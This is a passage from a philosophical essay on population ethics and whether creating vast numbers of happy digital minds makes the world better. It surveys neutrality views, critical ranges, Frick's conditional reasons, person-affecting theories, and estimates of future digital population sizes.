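People who accept the procreation asymmetry have a strong motive to accept greedy neutrality. Suppose society creates a trillion digital minds with welfare of 60, and a million others end up at −60. On the asymmetry, the million miserable lives make the world worse and the trillion happy ones are neutral. If a bad thing and a neutral thing always added up to a bad thing, this future would be worse than Humans Only, no matter how many happy minds it contained or how few miserable ones. By the same reasoning, it would be better if no one were ever born again, since some future people are bound to have terrible lives. Greedy neutrality avoids these conclusions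 because it allows the happy lives to offset the badness of the miserable ones, which can make the two futures incomparable.

The drawback is that far more than a million minds can suffer without making the future worse. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 100 and a trillion digital minds live at 60, the future is not worse than Humans Only unless at least a trillion others live at −60. An asymmetrist might have hoped that the suffering of hundreds of billions would be enough to make it worse.

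Rabinowicz seems to be right about the definition, since "neither better nor worse" does not imply "safe to ignore". But Broome is right that people have relied on the stronger reading whenever they have left population out of their calculations, and neither Rabinowicz nor Qizilbash tries to defend that reading.

### Why should additions be incomparable?

Broome also suspects that incomparability is a fudge. Options are usually incomparable because they realise different values, such as patriotism and love of one's mother. In a mere addition, the only value at stake seems to be the number of people, if that is a value at all, and one future realises more of it. Broome compares this with a choice between two glasses of lemonade whose only value is the pleasure they give. If neither glass is better, it is natural to think they are equally good.

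To explain why additions are incomparable, Rabinowicz appeals to a general theory of value on which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them. That leaves cases in which it is permissible to prefer either one. Rabinowicz calls such things "on a par", a term he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

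On this account, each value of c in the neutral range represents a reasonable attitude to population. Someone who thinks a life must reach 30 for adding it to improve the world will prefer Content Minds to Humans Only, while someone who sets the threshold at 70 will prefer Humans Only. Neither is mistaken, and a more cautious person may accept several thresholds at once and leave the two futures unranked. But no one may reasonably prefer Content Minds to Joyful Minds, because Joyful Minds ranks higher at every threshold. The account is close to Narveson's early remark that the size of population one likes is a matter of taste, except that it allows only some preferences as reasonable.

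However, the limits do not protect existing people. Someone with a threshold of 30 prefers Costly Minds to Humans Only, and the limits permit this. Neutralists seem to want Costly Minds ranked below Humans Only, which requires a threshold above 59.9, and Helpful Minds ranked above it, which requires a threshold below 60.1. Very few thresholds meet both conditions, so almost everyone will either prefer both of these futures to Humans Only or prefer Humans Only to both.

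Qizilbash reports Broome's reply that opposite preferences may be permissible in matters of taste but not in questions about the world's moral value. Qizilbash answers that public morality may require some preferences and leave others open. Rabinowicz finds it dogmatic to assume exactly one permissible ranking of populations. Their position is easy to accept when a couple are deciding whether to have a child, but harder to accept for Costly Minds, where it would also leave open whether to prefer a future in which everybody now alive is worse off.

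Qizilbash developed another account of parity, which he calls the rough equality view. On this view, when two things are on a par, a slight improvement in one need not make it better than the other, but any significant improvement will. The neutral range then contains lives that are merely satisfactory, while adding miserable lives makes the world worse and adding flourishing lives makes it better. Qizilbash acknowledges that this is inconsistent with being neutral about all happy people. It implies that creating flourishing digital minds improves the world, and that only creating those with merely satisfactory lives is neutral.

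Broome objected that the resulting neutral range is too narrow, since most people would include lives that differ greatly in quality. Qizilbash offers several ways of widening it. "Merely satisfactory", in its ordinary sense, may cover a broad variety of lives. An added life might also have to be superlative, rather than just flourishing, to improve the world. Or the view could require only that significant changes in one direction make one outcome better than the other, which would allow a range with no upper limit. Each of these moves the view closer to Narveson's slogan and further from the idea of rough equality that motivated it.

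Qizilbash also tentatively suggests a "hunch" that might restrain greed. If adding people is only on a par with not adding them, it cannot justify any significant sacrifice of other values. If 10 units for every living person is significant, the hunch would rule out Costly Minds. But it would conflict with the argument from Dull Minds, because one would again have to deny that the gains of a trillion minds outweigh the losses of 10 billion people. Qizilbash also doubts whether it makes sense to extend his view beyond mere additions at all.

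Another of Broome's objections faces a serious counterexample. The edges of the neutral range are surely vague. Suppose level 60 is clearly inside the range, and it is unclear whether 100 is. Then it is indeterminate whether adding minds at 100 makes the world better, but determinate that it does not make the world worse. Broome held that this combination is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, it must also be indeterminate whether B is better than A. Rabinowicz cites the counterexample, which comes from Erik Carlson. Suppose two philosophers are equally good in all respects, except that one has rhetorical skills the other lacks, and it is indeterminate whether rhetoric is part of philosophical excellence. Then it is indeterminate whether the skilled speaker is the better philosopher, but she is certainly not the worse one. Broome acknowledged the force of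 the example in a late footnote to his book.

### Objections to critical ranges

Even if neutrality may be somewhat greedy, too much greed would make it incredible. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley (2022) argues that the formula with a range of values for c, which he calls a critical-range view, makes neutrality as greedy as it could be. For any wonderful population and any dreadful one, adding some number of lives in the neutral range prevents the wonderful population from being better than the dreadful one. Some of these views imply this even when the added lives contain a little happiness and no suffering.

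Suppose we add to the five futures one with the same 10 billion people, all at −80, and no digital minds. At c = 0 this future has a value of −800 and Content Minds has a value of 60,800. At c = 100 the miserable future has a value of −1,800 and Content Minds has a value of −40,200. The formula therefore implies that Content Minds, in which everyone has a good life, is not better than a future in which everyone is miserable. Lowering the top of the range avoids this result only if the top falls below 61.6, which is barely above the level of the digital minds.

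This result is much harder to accept than the verdict on global warming, because it involves no mixture of good and bad effects to weigh. Every existing person is better off by 160 units in Content Minds, and no newcomer has a life that is bad for it. A defender can insist that "not better" does not mean "equally good", and that preferring the miserable future is permissible only because of thresholds near 100. But if so, those thresholds were never reasonable, and the neutral range should not have included them.

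Thornley's second objection concerns where the range starts relative to zero. If it started at 20, digital minds at level 10 would have good lives and yet make the world worse at every c. Creating enough of them would then be worse than creating any given population in torment, which philosophers call a sadistic conclusion. A range that starts at zero avoids this, but Rabinowicz concedes that on his theory, creating some number of miserable lives can still be incomparable with creating a much larger number of lives in the neutral range. With a range from 0 to 100, for example, creating a million minds at −60 is not worse than creating a trillion at 60, because at c = 100 the million contribute −160 million units and the trillion contribute −40 trillion.

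The edges of the range also cause trouble. One digital mind at 101 is not worse than any number at 99, since at c = 100 each mind at 99 counts against its future. Thornley thinks such a break is harmless in itself but objects to where it must occur. He imagines lives that contain a minute of dreamless sleep and a few seconds of happiness. If the range ends between one second and two, a single life with two seconds of happiness is not worse than any number of lives with one second.

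He also finds that the formula allows too little incomparability. When two futures contain the same number of individuals, c cancels out because it is subtracted equally often from both. All four futures with digital minds therefore rank by their totals. But individual lives can also be incomparable. Thornley compares a turbulent life of extreme highs and lows with a drab life of Muzak and potatoes. Adding a little ketchup would improve the drab life without making it better than the turbulent one, so it seems that neither life is better and that they are not equally good. Designers of digital minds might have to choose which of two such lives to create in enormous numbers.

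Thornley's alternative begins with trade-offs within a life. A child who must eat a hundred peas to earn some jelly may find the bargain neither worth making nor worth refusing, and removing one pea need not change that. Thornley infers that the exchange rates between goods and bads are imprecise, and that this makes lives and populations incomparable. He claims that his view avoids every form of sadism and the most troubling cases of greed.

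Rabinowicz suggests an alternative for those who find the sadistic comparisons too implausible. There may be a band of well-being levels at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, and the neutral range could be set to match that band. Then any life that is good for whoever lives it makes the world better, and any life that is bad for whoever lives it makes the world worse. He adds that this would also avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, because lives worth living would no longer be only marginally better than lives worth not living. The proposal is attractive, but it gives up neutrality about happy people altogether. On this view, if digital minds at 60 have lives that are good for them, Content Minds is better than Humans Only.

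### Assessing a large digital population

Defenders of neutrality have shown that one can consistently treat mere additions as neither better nor worse. Someone judging a proposal to create digital minds will want to know how much this result helps them decide.

When the number of digital minds is modest, this gives neutralists much of what they want. Suppose the proposal would create 1 billion digital minds at 60, one for every ten people. If every living person loses 10 units as a result, creating the minds is worse than creating none, because even at c = 0 they contribute only 60 billion units against a loss of 100 billion. If every living person gains 10 units, creating them is better than creating none, because even at c = 100 they subtract only 40 billion. In both cases the effect on existing people decides the question, as neutralists hoped. With a trillion minds, the effect on existing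 people almost never decides it, because each unit of c shifts the comparison by a thousand billion units, ten times what all the humans together stand to gain or lose.

The assessor might respond by narrowing the range. But to recover both verdicts for a trillion minds at 60, the whole range would have to fit in the narrow band between 59.9 and 60.1. If its top were at 50, the digital minds would lie above it, and even Costly Minds would be better than Humans Only. If its bottom were at 70, every future with digital minds at 60 would be worse than Humans Only, including Helpful Minds. The verdict then depends entirely on where the range lies relative to the quality of life the designers achieve. The neutrality intuition doesn't settle where the range lies, beyond excluding lives below zero.

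Comparisons between populations of the same size give definite answers, but not person-affecting ones. Joyful Minds ranks above Helpful Minds at every c, even though every human is 10 units worse off in it. With the number of minds fixed, taking 10 units from each human is an improvement under the formula whenever each of the trillion minds gains more than a tenth of a unit as a result. Neutralists who came to their view because they care about existing people will need a further principle to protect those people.

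Greedy neutrality therefore provides no ranking between creating digital minds on a vast scale and not creating them. This does not mean that anything is permissible. Rabinowicz sets aside the question of how to choose between incomparable options, and Broome suggests that what remains of the intuition may concern our responsibilities rather than the goodness of the outcome.

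## Neutrality as a claim about reasons, not about value

Broome gives up neutrality about the goodness of outcomes but leaves room for neutrality about duties. He suggests that a couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless, and asks whether the same holds on a larger scale. In his view, the change in population will make global warming either very good or very bad, but perhaps population is not something we are morally responsible for, in which case we may ignore that change. If so, the society with idle machines would be permitted to choose Humans Only even if Content Minds were far better.

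This fallback avoids greedy neutrality because it does not treat added lives as neutral in value. But Broome raises it only as a possibility, and he does not explain why nobody would be responsible for bringing about so large an improvement. In the couple's case, the obvious explanation is that pregnancy and two decades of child-rearing are a lot to demand of anyone, and most people think we may decline to do the best thing when it is very burdensome. That explanation does not apply to creating minds on machines that would otherwise stand idle. Anyone who thinks society may leave the machines idle needs an explanation that works even when creating the minds burdens nobody.

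### Reasons that depend on someone's existence

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that most theories of population share a mistaken assumption, that the proper response to anything valuable is to promote it, so that as much of it exists as possible. If well-being were valuable in this way, there would be no deep difference between making an existing individual happier and creating a new, happy one.

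As Frick points out, other values do not work like this. We have reason to treat one another justly, but no reason to create more people so that they can treat one another justly. If we did, no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add more people who treat one another justly.

His main comparison is with promises, which Narveson had used more briefly. If Ann promises to walk Ben's dog, Ben acquires a claim on her, and her reason to walk the dog depends on that claim. If she never makes the promise, nobody has a claim and nothing has gone wrong. Frick argues that reasons to give someone well-being likewise depend on that individual's existence. Applied to a happy digital mind that society could create, his argument goes like this:

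1. It matters that the mind has well-being only because the mind itself matters.
2. The mind matters because it has moral status, which it has in virtue of its properties, such as having a good of its own and being able to choose ends.
3. If society never creates the mind, it has no properties and so no moral status.
4. So if society never creates the mind, the absence of its happiness is not a matter of moral concern.
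5. If there were a moral reason to create the mind just because it would be happy, failing to create it would be a matter of moral concern. So there is no such reason.

An unmade promise is therefore no loss, and neither is an uncreated happy mind.

Frick still has to explain why we have reason not to create miserable minds, since they don't exist in advance either. He appeals to standards that apply only if we do a certain thing. Someone climbing Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask, but someone who stays in the lowlands does not. Lacking a mask is therefore a reason not to climb, but having one is not a reason to climb. Similarly, the standard that a mind's life should be at least worth living applies only if we create that mind.

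On his account, a developer has a reason, even before she creates a mind, to ensure that if she creates it, its life is worth living. A reason that arose only once the mind existed would come too late if its life was bound to be miserable. She can comply with the earlier reason by giving the mind a good life or by not creating it. If a good life is impossible, she can comply only by not creating the mind, so she has a reason against creating it. If a good life is possible, she complies just as well by not creating the mind as by creating it and giving it a good life.

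Frick concedes that this notion of a standard already contains the asymmetry, since failing a standard counts against an action but meeting it does not count in favour. Appealing to it without an independent argument about happy lives would beg the question, so the case for neutrality depends on the five steps.

### A developer with nothing to lose

Suppose a developer has spare machines and can run a new mind on them at welfare level 60 or 90, with no cost or risk to anyone. According to Frick, she has no moral reason to run it rather than leave the machines idle. But if she does run it, she has a reason to choose 90 over 60. He calls such reasons "contrastive" because they favour one option over another without favouring either over doing nothing.

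Frick extends this to cases where the two levels belong to different individuals. This solves what Parfit called the non-identity problem, which asks how it can be wrong to create someone with a mediocre life when that individual could not have existed otherwise. Software developers might face this problem constantly, since a design change that makes a mind happier might also make it a different mind. Presentists and necessitarians have no reason to prefer the happier one. Frick says the developer has a contrastive reason to create it, because she should want any mind she creates to have a life that goes as well as possible in absolute terms.

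On this account, a developer who creates a mind at 60 when she could have created one at 90 is open to justified criticism, while a developer who creates nobody is not. The first developer can be criticized even though she has produced a good life, just as a person who keeps a promise carelessly may deserve blame that a person who promised nothing does not.

The analogy between lives and promises is less convincing when it comes to the value of a kept promise. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay critical of Frick, points out that breaking a promise is bad but keeping one is merely neutral, so a person who makes a promise can at best avoid doing wrong. If lives were like promises, the best a new life could do morally would be to avoid being bad, which the essay calls an insult to the value of humanity. Frick can reply that he wants existing people to flourish, not just to avoid misery.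 But he wants this only on the condition that they exist, so he has no reason to be glad that there are any flourishing people rather than none.

The essay also identifies a gap in the argument. Frick allows that the misery a mind would suffer if we created it can give us a reason not to create it, even though the mind need not exist if we act on that reason. Why, then, can't the happiness a mind would enjoy give us a reason to create it? Frick's answer is that if we don't create the happy mind, there is nobody whose missing happiness we should regret. But if we don't create the miserable mind, there is likewise nobody whose escape we should celebrate, and Frick still allows that we can have a reason not to create it.

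This objection seems to succeed against the fifth step, which assumes that ignoring a reason must leave something to regret. That assumption already favours reasons to avoid bad lives over reasons to create good ones. The analogy still shows that reasons conditional on someone's existence are coherent and familiar, but not that all reasons of well-being are of that kind. A happy life, unlike a kept promise, is good for the one who lives it, and Frick accepts that creating someone with such a life benefits them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise the account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but consider it more plausible than earlier attempts.

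Digital minds raise a further difficulty for the preference for happier minds, because designers could choose how happy each mind is capable of being. Suppose one mind reaches its maximum happiness of 60, while another reaches 90 but could have reached 150. If each mind is judged by its own capacities, the first meets its standard and the second falls short, so the developer should create the less happy mind. Frick avoids this by measuring both on one scale with no upper limit. The critical essay questions whether this scale fits a theory based on regret for someone's sake, since nobody has reason to lament, for a chicken's sake, that its life is not as rich as a human's.

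### How an unused option can change a duty

Whether society must give digital minds the best lives it can may also depend on what else it could do. This problem is especially clear for necessitarians, who hold that society must choose Joyful Minds if the only alternative is Content Minds, because the digital minds then exist either way. If Humans Only is also available, they count only the humans, who exist in every future, so society may choose any of the three, including Content Minds.

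The duty to a trillion minds thus disappears merely because the machines could be left idle. A developer who wanted to avoid the expense of better lives would only need to keep the option of cancelling the launch. Frick's account does not have this result, because his contrastive reason favours Joyful Minds over Content Minds whether or not Humans Only is available.

Not every effect of this kind is suspicious, however. Frick borrows an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. If we can save them only by throwing a bystander, Peter, in front of it, which would paralyse him, many people think we must let the five die. Suppose we could also permissibly divert the trolley towards Peter, which would kill him. Then throwing him may become permissible too, since it harms him less than diverting the trolley would. The option of diverting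 the trolley changes what we may do even if we never take it.

Frick uses this feature of moral reasons to resist Broome's argument that any neutral range is greedy. In his view, one future is better than another, in a given choice, just when and because we have more reason overall to bring it about. If society can choose only between Humans Only and Dull Minds, in which humans are at 80 and digital minds at 50, it has no reason against creating the minds, whose lives would go as well as they could. Dull Minds is therefore not worse. But if society can also choose Costly Minds, with humans at 70 and digital minds at 60, Frick would say that the inequality in Dull Minds is an avoidable injustice, which makes Dull Minds worse than Humans Only. Humans Only is then best, Costly Minds second and Dull Minds last.

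Broome's argument depends on Dull Minds being no worse than Humans Only, and Frick accepts this only when those are the only two options. He can therefore say that Costly Minds is worse than Humans Only because every human loses 10 units, and that the digital minds' happiness is no reason in its favour. Neutralists wanted this ranking but could not get it from a neutral range. The drawback is that which of two futures is better depends on whether a third was possible. Parfit thought this could not be true. Frick agrees that it could not be if each future had a fixed amount of goodness that came before our reasons, but he denies that futures have such an amount.

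### A sequence that everyone would reject

Dependence on the available options is harder to defend when the options change because of what we do. Suppose a necessitarian society has three choices for its idle machines. It can leave them idle, which gives Humans Only. It can launch a trillion minds with a careful design, which gives Joyful Minds. Or it can launch the same minds hastily, which puts each mind at 50 but saves enough money to put each human at 81.

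At this point the minds might never exist, so only the humans count. The hasty launch gives the humans 81 instead of 80, so society must choose it.

Once the minds are running, society learns that it can raise each mind's well-being from 50 to 60, but only by lowering each human's from 81 to 70. The minds now exist whatever society does, so their well-being counts. They would gain 10,000 billion units in total and the humans would lose 110 billion, so society must make the transfer. The careful design is no longer possible, and the result is Costly Minds.

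Compared with Joyful Minds, which was available at the start, each human is 10 units worse off and each digital mind is 30 units worse off. Yet society did what necessitarianism required at each step.

A society that looked ahead would avoid this. It would predict that a hasty launch leaves the humans at 70, and would choose Humans Only or Joyful Minds instead. Foresight helps less if the careful design is unavailable. The humans would then like to launch hastily and stay at 81, but they know they will be required to give up 11 units each once the minds exist, so they leave the machines idle. They could do better by passing a law that forbids the transfer, but then necessitarians would have to recommend a law that prevents what they will later regard as a duty.

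### Theories that compare the options

Several philosophers have developed theories that give no single, fixed answer to who counts. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* classifies many of them. On comparativist views, such as the one Jacob Ross proposed in 2015, we compare two options by looking at those who exist in both. Ross thinks that considerations beyond how people fare matter too.

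Joyful Minds beats Content Minds in such a comparison, because the trillion digital minds exist in both and fare better in Joyful Minds. Humans Only ties with each of them, because only the humans exist in both options compared. If society may choose any option that no other option beats, it may choose Humans Only or Joyful Minds but not Content Minds, which is the result most neutralists want.

The rule fails when every option loses to some other option, because it then forbids them all. This is true of the three pairings of the minds X, Y and Z, which beat one another in a circle. Abelard Podgorski treats the options like teams in a tournament, with a rule that picks the winners from all the wins and losses. A symmetrical rule would allow all three pairings, which seems right, since they differ only in which mind gets what.

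On Christopher Meacham's theory (2012), we should instead minimise harm. An individual suffers harm to the extent that its well-being is lower than it could have been, but nobody suffers harm in an outcome where they never exist. The table applies this to the four outcomes of the sequence, where the highest possible well-being is 81 for a human and 90 for a digital mind.

| Outcome | Level of the humans | Level of the digital minds | Total harm (billions of units) |
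|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Only | 80 | none exist | 10 |
| Joyful Minds | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Hasty launch, no transfer | 81 | 50 | 40,000 |
| Costly Minds | 70 | 60 | 30,110 |

Society may therefore choose Humans Only or Joyful Minds, and it has no reason to begin the disastrous sequence. The gain of one unit for each human is tiny compared with the harm to the minds, and that harm counts if the minds come to exist.

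These theories still face the non-identity problem. If the design that yields level 90 would produce different minds from the design that yields 60, nobody in the less happy population could have been happier. Thornley calls a view "narrow" if it says we may then create either population. A "wide" view pairs up the different minds and treats each pair as if they were the same individual, so that we must create the happier ones. Podgorski's view is narrow, Meacham's is wide, and Teruji Thomas has constructed versions of both.

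Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, also addresses what to do when nobody knows how the minds will fare, a question any real developer would face. His principles reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, and choices that affect many individuals to one-person cases. He wants to fit the procreation asymmetry into a complete theory of what we ought to do, whatever one thinks about whether happiness can offset misery.

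### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that neither narrow nor wide views can be right. Suppose a developer can run mind X at level 1 or a different mind, Y, at level 100. Narrow views allow either. Now suppose she can also run both at level 10. If she may still run X alone, she may choose a future that seems worse than running both, which is better for X and gives Y a good life. If she may run both, she may choose a future that seems worse than running Y alone at 100. The only other possibility is that she must run Y alone, but then adding an option she may not choose has made it wrong to run X alone, which was permissible before.

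A defender of narrow views might accept this last result, since the trolley case shows that extra options can change what is permissible. But that happens in the trolley case because the new option is itself permissible and would be worse for Peter. Here the new option is forbidden, so it is harder to see why its presence should matter.

Wide views avoid this problem because they require the developer to run Y rather than X from the start. But they face another if she decides on Monday whether to run X at 1 and on Friday whether to run Y at 100, with neither choice affecting the other mind. Suppose she runs X on Monday. If she must then run Y, her duty on Friday depends on what she did on Monday, even though running Y does nothing for X. If she need not run Y, she may end up with X alone, which wide views forbid when she chooses with a single switch. Thornley thinks that neither past choices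 of this kind nor the number of switches should matter morally. He concludes that we are required to create people who would have good lives, if all else is equal.

Supporters of wide views could reply that past choices often affect our duties, as when a promise made on Monday creates a duty on Friday. But a promise creates a duty to someone, and it is unclear to whom the developer would owe the creation of Y. The developer cannot owe it to X, who gains nothing, or to Y, who does not exist yet. The reply would be stronger if supporters could identify something wrong with the two choices together that was not wrong with either one.

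Copying digital minds raises another problem for views that treat additional individuals differently from existing ones. If a developer copies a running mind, the copy might be a new individual, whose happiness creates no duty, or a continuation of the old one, whose happiness does. Thornley considers an argument that these views therefore make our duties depend on questions of personal identity that have no real answer. He has some sympathy with this argument but relies instead on cases of fission, in which one person divides into two. He argues that person-affecting views either lead to versions of the problems they were supposed to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

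### What neutralists would concede to totalists

Broome's fallback concedes that adding happy minds can make the world better. If level 60 is above his single neutral level, Content Minds is better than Humans Only. If a software fault were about to start a trillion happy minds with no effect on anyone else, neutralists of Broome's kind would have to regard this as good news. They would also have to say that a government makes the world worse if it stops a willing developer from creating the minds, so the ban would need a justification even though the developer's own choice not to create them would not.

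Frick does not concede this. He thinks that neither Content Minds nor Humans Only is better, because we have no reason to choose one over the other. He agrees with totalists only about how to treat the minds that society does create, including those that would not have existed under a different design. Totalists think society must choose Costly Minds over Humans Only, while Frick thinks it has reason to reject Costly Minds. Other neutralists fall between them. Thornley calls a view "soft" if it allows society to impose losses on existing people to create happy lives but never requires it, and "hard" if it forbids this.

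In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer explores a different compromise, which separates reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a new life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a permitting reason, which can justify creating a life that contains some suffering but can never make it our duty. The happiness of a possible mind therefore counts in favour of creating it, as totalists believe and Frick denies.

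It is less clear that a permitting reason is enough for the developer with idle machines. When an act has drawbacks, its benefits might justify it without requiring it, because the person acting may reasonably care about the drawbacks. Here there are none for the developer or anyone else, so totalists will ask what could make it permissible to decline. A neutralist can answer that nobody has a claim on her to create the minds, which is Frick's point about the unmade promise. But totalists don't think a duty to improve the world has to be owed to someone.

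## How much of a digital future's value neutrality removes

Totalists think that a developer who leaves her machines idle forgoes something valuable, while neutralists think she does nothing that needs justifying. The practical size of this disagreement depends on how much of the future's well-being would belong to minds that nobody has to create. In Content Minds, the digital minds have 60,000 billion of the 60,800 billion units of well-being, or about 98.7%. In Joyful Minds, they have 99.1%. When deciding whether to create the minds, presentists ignore the minds' well-being and count only the 800 billion units of the people alive now. People who believe in a neutral range do not treat the minds' well-being as zero, but they cannot use it to rank either future above Humans Only.

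These percentages depend on the assumed trillion digital minds. If N billion digital minds live at 60 alongside 10 billion people at 80, their share of the total is 60N ÷ (60N + 800). The share reaches half at about 13 billion digital minds, or about 1.3 per person.

### How large the digital population might be

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025, most of them digital minds researchers, AI specialists, forecasters and philosophers. They defined digital minds as computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's, which excludes any systems that have well-being without experience. The median participant thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle. The median probability that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by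 2100.

Participants then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how many years later the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. If the last figure is right, a population on the scale of Content Minds could exist within a decade of the first digital mind. But excluding participants who answered "never", the mean answer for a trillion was about 498 years, because a few expected growth to take centuries or longer.

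Much of the disagreement is about computing power. One argument for fast growth starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a trillion minds would need 10²⁷ operations per second. We may have that much effective computing power, which includes expected gains from better algorithms as well as more chips, when the first digital mind appears. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second as an illustrative figure for the peak capacity of all relevant processors in 2050. That would run only 20 billion such minds, even if the processors did nothing else. A trillion minds by mid-century would therefore require much more efficient software, minds that need far less computing than a brain, or faster hardware growth than Shiller's example assumes.

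A more basic limitation of the survey for our purposes is that a capacity for welfare includes a capacity to suffer, so a trillion minds that could flourish might be miserable. Most participants expected the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one to be neutral or positive, but 20% expected it to be negative. The sample was also not neutral, since most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism. The ten-year figure applies only to a scenario that the median participant thought less likely than not.

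Shiller counts AI systems with visible traits that make them candidates for moral concern, such as stable goals, a steady personality and the ability to learn. He doesn't address their welfare and leaves open whether any of them is conscious. In his main method, he estimates how many people or firms will adopt each possible product, from virtual friends to robot pets to automated researchers. The median total is 4.8 million systems in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. For 2050, the mean is 12 billion and the upper estimate is 91 billion.

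The median and the mean differ because they reflect different kinds of systems. At the median, most are companions, assistants and game characters, and each person wants only a limited number of those. The mean depends on less likely scenarios in which firms run huge numbers of automated workers or people fill simulated worlds with artificial inhabitants, and human demand for company doesn't limit their number.

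Applying the formula to Shiller's numbers, and to the trillion from the survey, gives a sense of how much neutrality could remove.

| Size of the digital population | Source of the number | Digital minds' share of total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 million | Shiller's median for 2030 | 0.04% |
| 1.3 billion | Shiller's median for 2050 | 9% |
| 12 billion | Shiller's mean for 2050 | 48% |
| 91 billion | Shiller's upper estimate for 2050 | 87% |
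| 1 trillion | Survey median, ten years after the first digital mind | 98.7% |

The shares are based on the assumption that every system in the count has a life at level 60. Shiller does not claim this, and it would be generous for many of the systems. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, and thinks the most numerous systems will probably lack robust, continuous lives. Even so, the table shows that neutrality might make little difference to how we assess the next few decades but an enormous difference to how we assess the period after that.

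### What neutralists still count

A digital future can still have moral value if we set aside the happiness of possible minds. Totalists rank Helpful Minds above Humans Only by 60,100 billion units, and the humans' gain is about one six-hundredth of that. For presentists and necessitarians, that gain is the only reason to create the minds, but it is still a good reason.

Most neutralists also count misery, and under the procreation asymmetry it affects their verdicts far more than it affects those of totalists. Suppose one in every hundred digital minds in Content Minds lives at −60 instead of 60. The total falls from 60,800 billion units to 59,600 billion, which totalists would still rank far above Humans Only. A presentist who accepts the asymmetry counts only the miserable newcomers, so the score falls from 800 billion to 200 billion. On this view, that is as bad as lowering every living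 human from 80 to 20. With a neutral range, this future and Humans Only would instead be incomparable.

The survey participants gave several reasons to expect some misery. Training might be painful if it relies on reward and punishment, many systems might do monotonous work, and users who see the systems as tools might neglect or abuse them. The participants were optimistic overall, but someone who accepts the asymmetry could still worry, because a population with positive net welfare can include billions of terrible lives.

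This affects how one should judge a ban on creating digital minds. Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium until 2040 would be good, and opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. A totalist has to weigh the suffering a moratorium would prevent against all the good lives it would postpone or rule out. A neutralist can leave out those good lives and consider only suffering and the effects on people who exist anyway. Neutralists will therefore often find a ban easier to justify, even though they care no less than totalists about digital minds once those minds exist.

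For presentists, that concern begins as soon as the minds are running. After the launch of Content Minds, neglecting the minds or shutting them down would harm a trillion existing individuals, a hundred times the number of humans. The value that neutrality removes from today's decision would count in full in decisions made after the launch, which might come only a decade after the first digital mind if the survey's median is right.

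Society might also never face a simple choice between creating digital minds and creating none. Survey participants disagreed about what proportion of digital minds humans will create on purpose, with a median estimate of 37%. One large group expected almost none, another expected almost all, and a smaller group gave answers near the middle. If digital minds mostly emerge as by-products of commercial AI, society may have little control over whether they exist but some control over how well they live.

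In that case neutrality might remove much less. On Frick's account, it removes 60,000 billion units from the choice of whether to create the minds at 60, but nothing from the choice between creating them at 60 and creating them at 90.

### Does humanity matter in itself?

A neutralist can also value things other than well-being. Philosophers have explored this most fully in discussions of human extinction. On the total view, extinction would be bad because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives, but neutralists cannot give that reason. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the harms to existing people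 count as reasons on a contractualist view, which judges actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

On that view, a painless extinction to which everyone had happily agreed would seem not to be wrong. Frick wants a further reason to prevent extinction without giving up neutrality. *On the survival of humanity* contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick develops, is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response is to try to sustain it. He compares humanity with natural wonders and great works of art. Someone who values a cathedral wants it to stand, but need not want as many cathedrals as possible.

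This is consistent with Frick's neutrality because he claims only that a life's being worth living is no moral reason to create it. There may be other reasons, such as having children so that humanity can continue. That reason does not depend on how happy the children will be, though Frick would still require that their lives be worth living.

Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes such views as a form of conservation, in which humanity is an existing valuable thing that we should preserve. This helps explain why they restore little of the value that neutrality removes from the five futures. The same 10 billion people live in all five, and adding a trillion minds does not make humanity a hundred times more worth preserving. If humans continue to have descendants alongside the digital minds, the value of preserving humanity is the same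 in Content Minds as in Humans Only.

The case is different if the people now alive have no children and leave the world to the digital minds. Whether anything of final value would then be lost depends on whether the digital minds could carry humanity on. Frick asks what the survival of humanity consists in but gives no positive answer. *‘Humanity’* takes up this question and argues that most people, when pressed, do not think humanity is simply all living humans. They seem to think of it as something like a corporate entity, independent of its parts.

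If that is right, digital minds could in principle inherit humanity's value. A university survives the death of its founders because new members take over its work, and digital minds that took over human languages, institutions and projects might belong to humanity in a similar way. But if humanity is a biological species, digital minds cannot belong to it, however human their culture. A third possibility is that humanity is valuable because of capacities such as rational thought and moral judgment. Digital minds could have those capacities too. That would make them valuable in their own right, but it would not show that they had preserved humanity, just as commissioning an equally fine painting does not preserve one that has been burned.

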